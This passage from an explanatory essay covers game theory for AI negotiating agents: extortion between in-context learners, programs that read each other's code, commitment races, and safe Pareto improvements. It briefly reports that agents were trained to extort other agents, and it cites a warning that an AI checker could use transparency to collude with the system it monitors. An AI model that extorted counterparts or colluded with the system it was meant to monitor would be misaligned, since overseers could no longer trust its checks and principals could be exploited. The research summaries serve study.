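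These experiments relied on a learner that retrained after every game, which few purchasing agents do. But a language model also adapts within a conversation, and Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this is enough to make an agent vulnerable to extortion. They first trained an agent to work out what kind of player it faced and respond to it during a 100-round game. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. When two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, they pushed each other into cooperating.

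Agents that spent half their training games with randomly chosen fixed strategies learned to cooperate with other learners. Agents that met only one other learner ended in mutual defection, and so did agents that received a label identifying each partner. Labels probably had this effect because an agent with a label has less need to adapt during the game, so its partner has less chance to shape its behavior. The label also identified a partner only as a fellow learner and did not guarantee how it would respond to cooperation. Likewise, knowing which model the lift maker uses may be little help to the pump maker unless the pump maker also knows how that model will respond.

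### Programs that read each other

Such a guarantee is possible if each program can read the other's code before acting. Consider a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which both firms submit this program:

```
if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate
otherwise, defect
```

The two programs match, so both cooperate and earn 3. If the lift maker submits anything else, the pump maker's program defects and the lift maker earns at most 1. Neither firm can gain by changing its program alone, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines as a program equilibrium. Cooperation is therefore stable even though the firms will never meet again, which is impossible in the ordinary game. The pump maker can also show goodwill without being exploited, because its program cooperates only with a program that is certain to cooperate too.

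This program demands an exact match, so if the lift maker's engineers add a blank line, both sides defect. A more flexible program cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Theorists have proved that two copies of the flexible program cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each seems to wait for the other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) recounts this result and turns the theory into proofs that a computer can check.

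A language model is much harder to read than either program. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers and on private instructions, and nobody can yet prove that it will send a forecast. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied partial transparency, in which a program has only a belief about its opponent. For example, a model might be able to question the other model without seeing inside it, or know only that both belong to the same family. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation and made cooperation more likely to spread. They warn that an AI system meant to check another's work could use the same knowledge to collude with it.

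The purchasing agents can avoid most of the difficulty by making only a small part of the system readable. Each firm could give its forecast to a short program on a neutral server, which releases both forecasts if both arrive and otherwise deletes whatever it has received. Each firm can inspect the program, whatever model negotiates for it. Where the firms can set this up, neither has to make a unilateral move with its forecast. They would still need unilateral moves for things a server cannot hold, such as a promise to go second.

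Readable programs leave open who gets the better deal. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a general theorem that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure alone, including very unequal outcomes. For example, the lift maker could submit a program that cooperates only if the pump maker pays most of the set-up fee, and the pump maker's best reply might be to pay. The firms then have to bargain over which programs to submit.

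### Commitments that collide

An AI agent could commit itself more firmly than a person can, for example by handing a negotiation to another program with fixed instructions that outsiders can audit. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AI systems, warns in a research agenda that such commitments can conflict. Suppose two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may have locked in their demands before either learns that the demands exceed the whole resource.

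Each system could add an escape clause, promising to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But each may decide that it is safer to leave the clause out, because a counterpart that expects it to back down has a reason to demand more. Transparency can help or harm. Clifton points out that a country under close watch will find it hard to build a doomsday device in secret, but also that a driver playing chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if nobody can see it.

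The pump maker's agent cannot yet make such a binding commitment, because its principal can rewrite its instructions overnight and the lift maker knows this. A firm that wants to give up this freedom should consider what would happen if its counterpart made the same commitment. Two agents can both keep a promise to match any forecast they receive, but they cannot both keep a promise never to accept second delivery.

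The Center on Long-Term Risk's main proposal is the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been, whatever the parties' original strategies were. It makes a failed negotiation less destructive without requiring the parties to agree on what is fair.

Suppose both purchasing agents insist on first delivery, and the lift maker's agent has orders to book all the supplier's spare capacity if the talks fail. Booking it would cost each firm $10,000. Now suppose both agents adopt an extra rule. They make the same demands as before, but if the talks fail and the other agent has the same rule, they order separately and leave the spare capacity alone. Each firm saves $10,000 without conceding anything. If only one agent has the rule, that agent behaves as it would have without it.

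Two other versions apply to more serious conflicts:

- In a simulated conflict, the parties accept the result of a simulation instead of fighting. Clifton's example is two countries that dispute a territory. If it is worth 100, one side has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a war would destroy 20 for each, fighting is worth 40 and 20 on average. Drawing the winner from a simulation that both trust is worth 60 and 40.
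- A surrogate goal gives an agent something artificial to care about, so that threats fall on that instead. The pump maker's agent might treat a balance of worthless tokens as if it were money, and yield to threats against the tokens exactly as often as to threats against its funds. If the lift maker carried out such a threat, the pump maker would lose only tokens.

These arrangements make failure less painful, which gives each side a reason to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers requiring each agent to make the same demands as it would if its counterpart had not joined the arrangement. To verify this, the counterpart has to know what the agent would have demanded in that case, which again requires readable code. The group expects advanced AI systems to adopt such arrangements by default, but worries that hasty early commitments could rule them out. It also says that current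 models are mostly poor at reasoning about them.

Safe Pareto improvements limit the damage when bargaining fails. They do not replace a conciliatory move, because the pump maker's agent wants bargaining to succeed. But offering to adopt one jointly is a good first move for a cautious agent, because it risks very little and benefits even a counterpart that distrusts the offer.

### What developers' rules promise

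For most commercial models, the nearest thing to readable code is the developer's published description of how they should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is conditional in much the same way as the programs above, because it makes courtesy or suspicion toward other AI agents depend on how they behave. Claude does not have to follow other agents' instructions. If a lift maker's agent announces that company policy requires the pump maker to share its forecast, a Claude agent may take the claim into account but does not have to comply.

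A counterpart that reads such a rule learns what to expect from the agent and how to avoid its suspicion. Suspicion depends on noticing ill intent, and an extortioner can be polite in every message and cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11. To see the pattern, the agent would have to compare what each side has gained over many orders. The lift maker also cannot verify whether the model is following its published rules in a particular negotiation, or what instructions the pump maker has added, so the rules are closer to a reputation than to a program that both sides can check.

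Rules about courtesy also leave the size of concessions to the principal. The pump maker could publish its own rule, such as sharing one month of forecasts for each month it receives and risking no more than $1,000 at any step. But it should keep its lowest acceptable terms private, because a counterpart that knows them has no reason to offer anything better.
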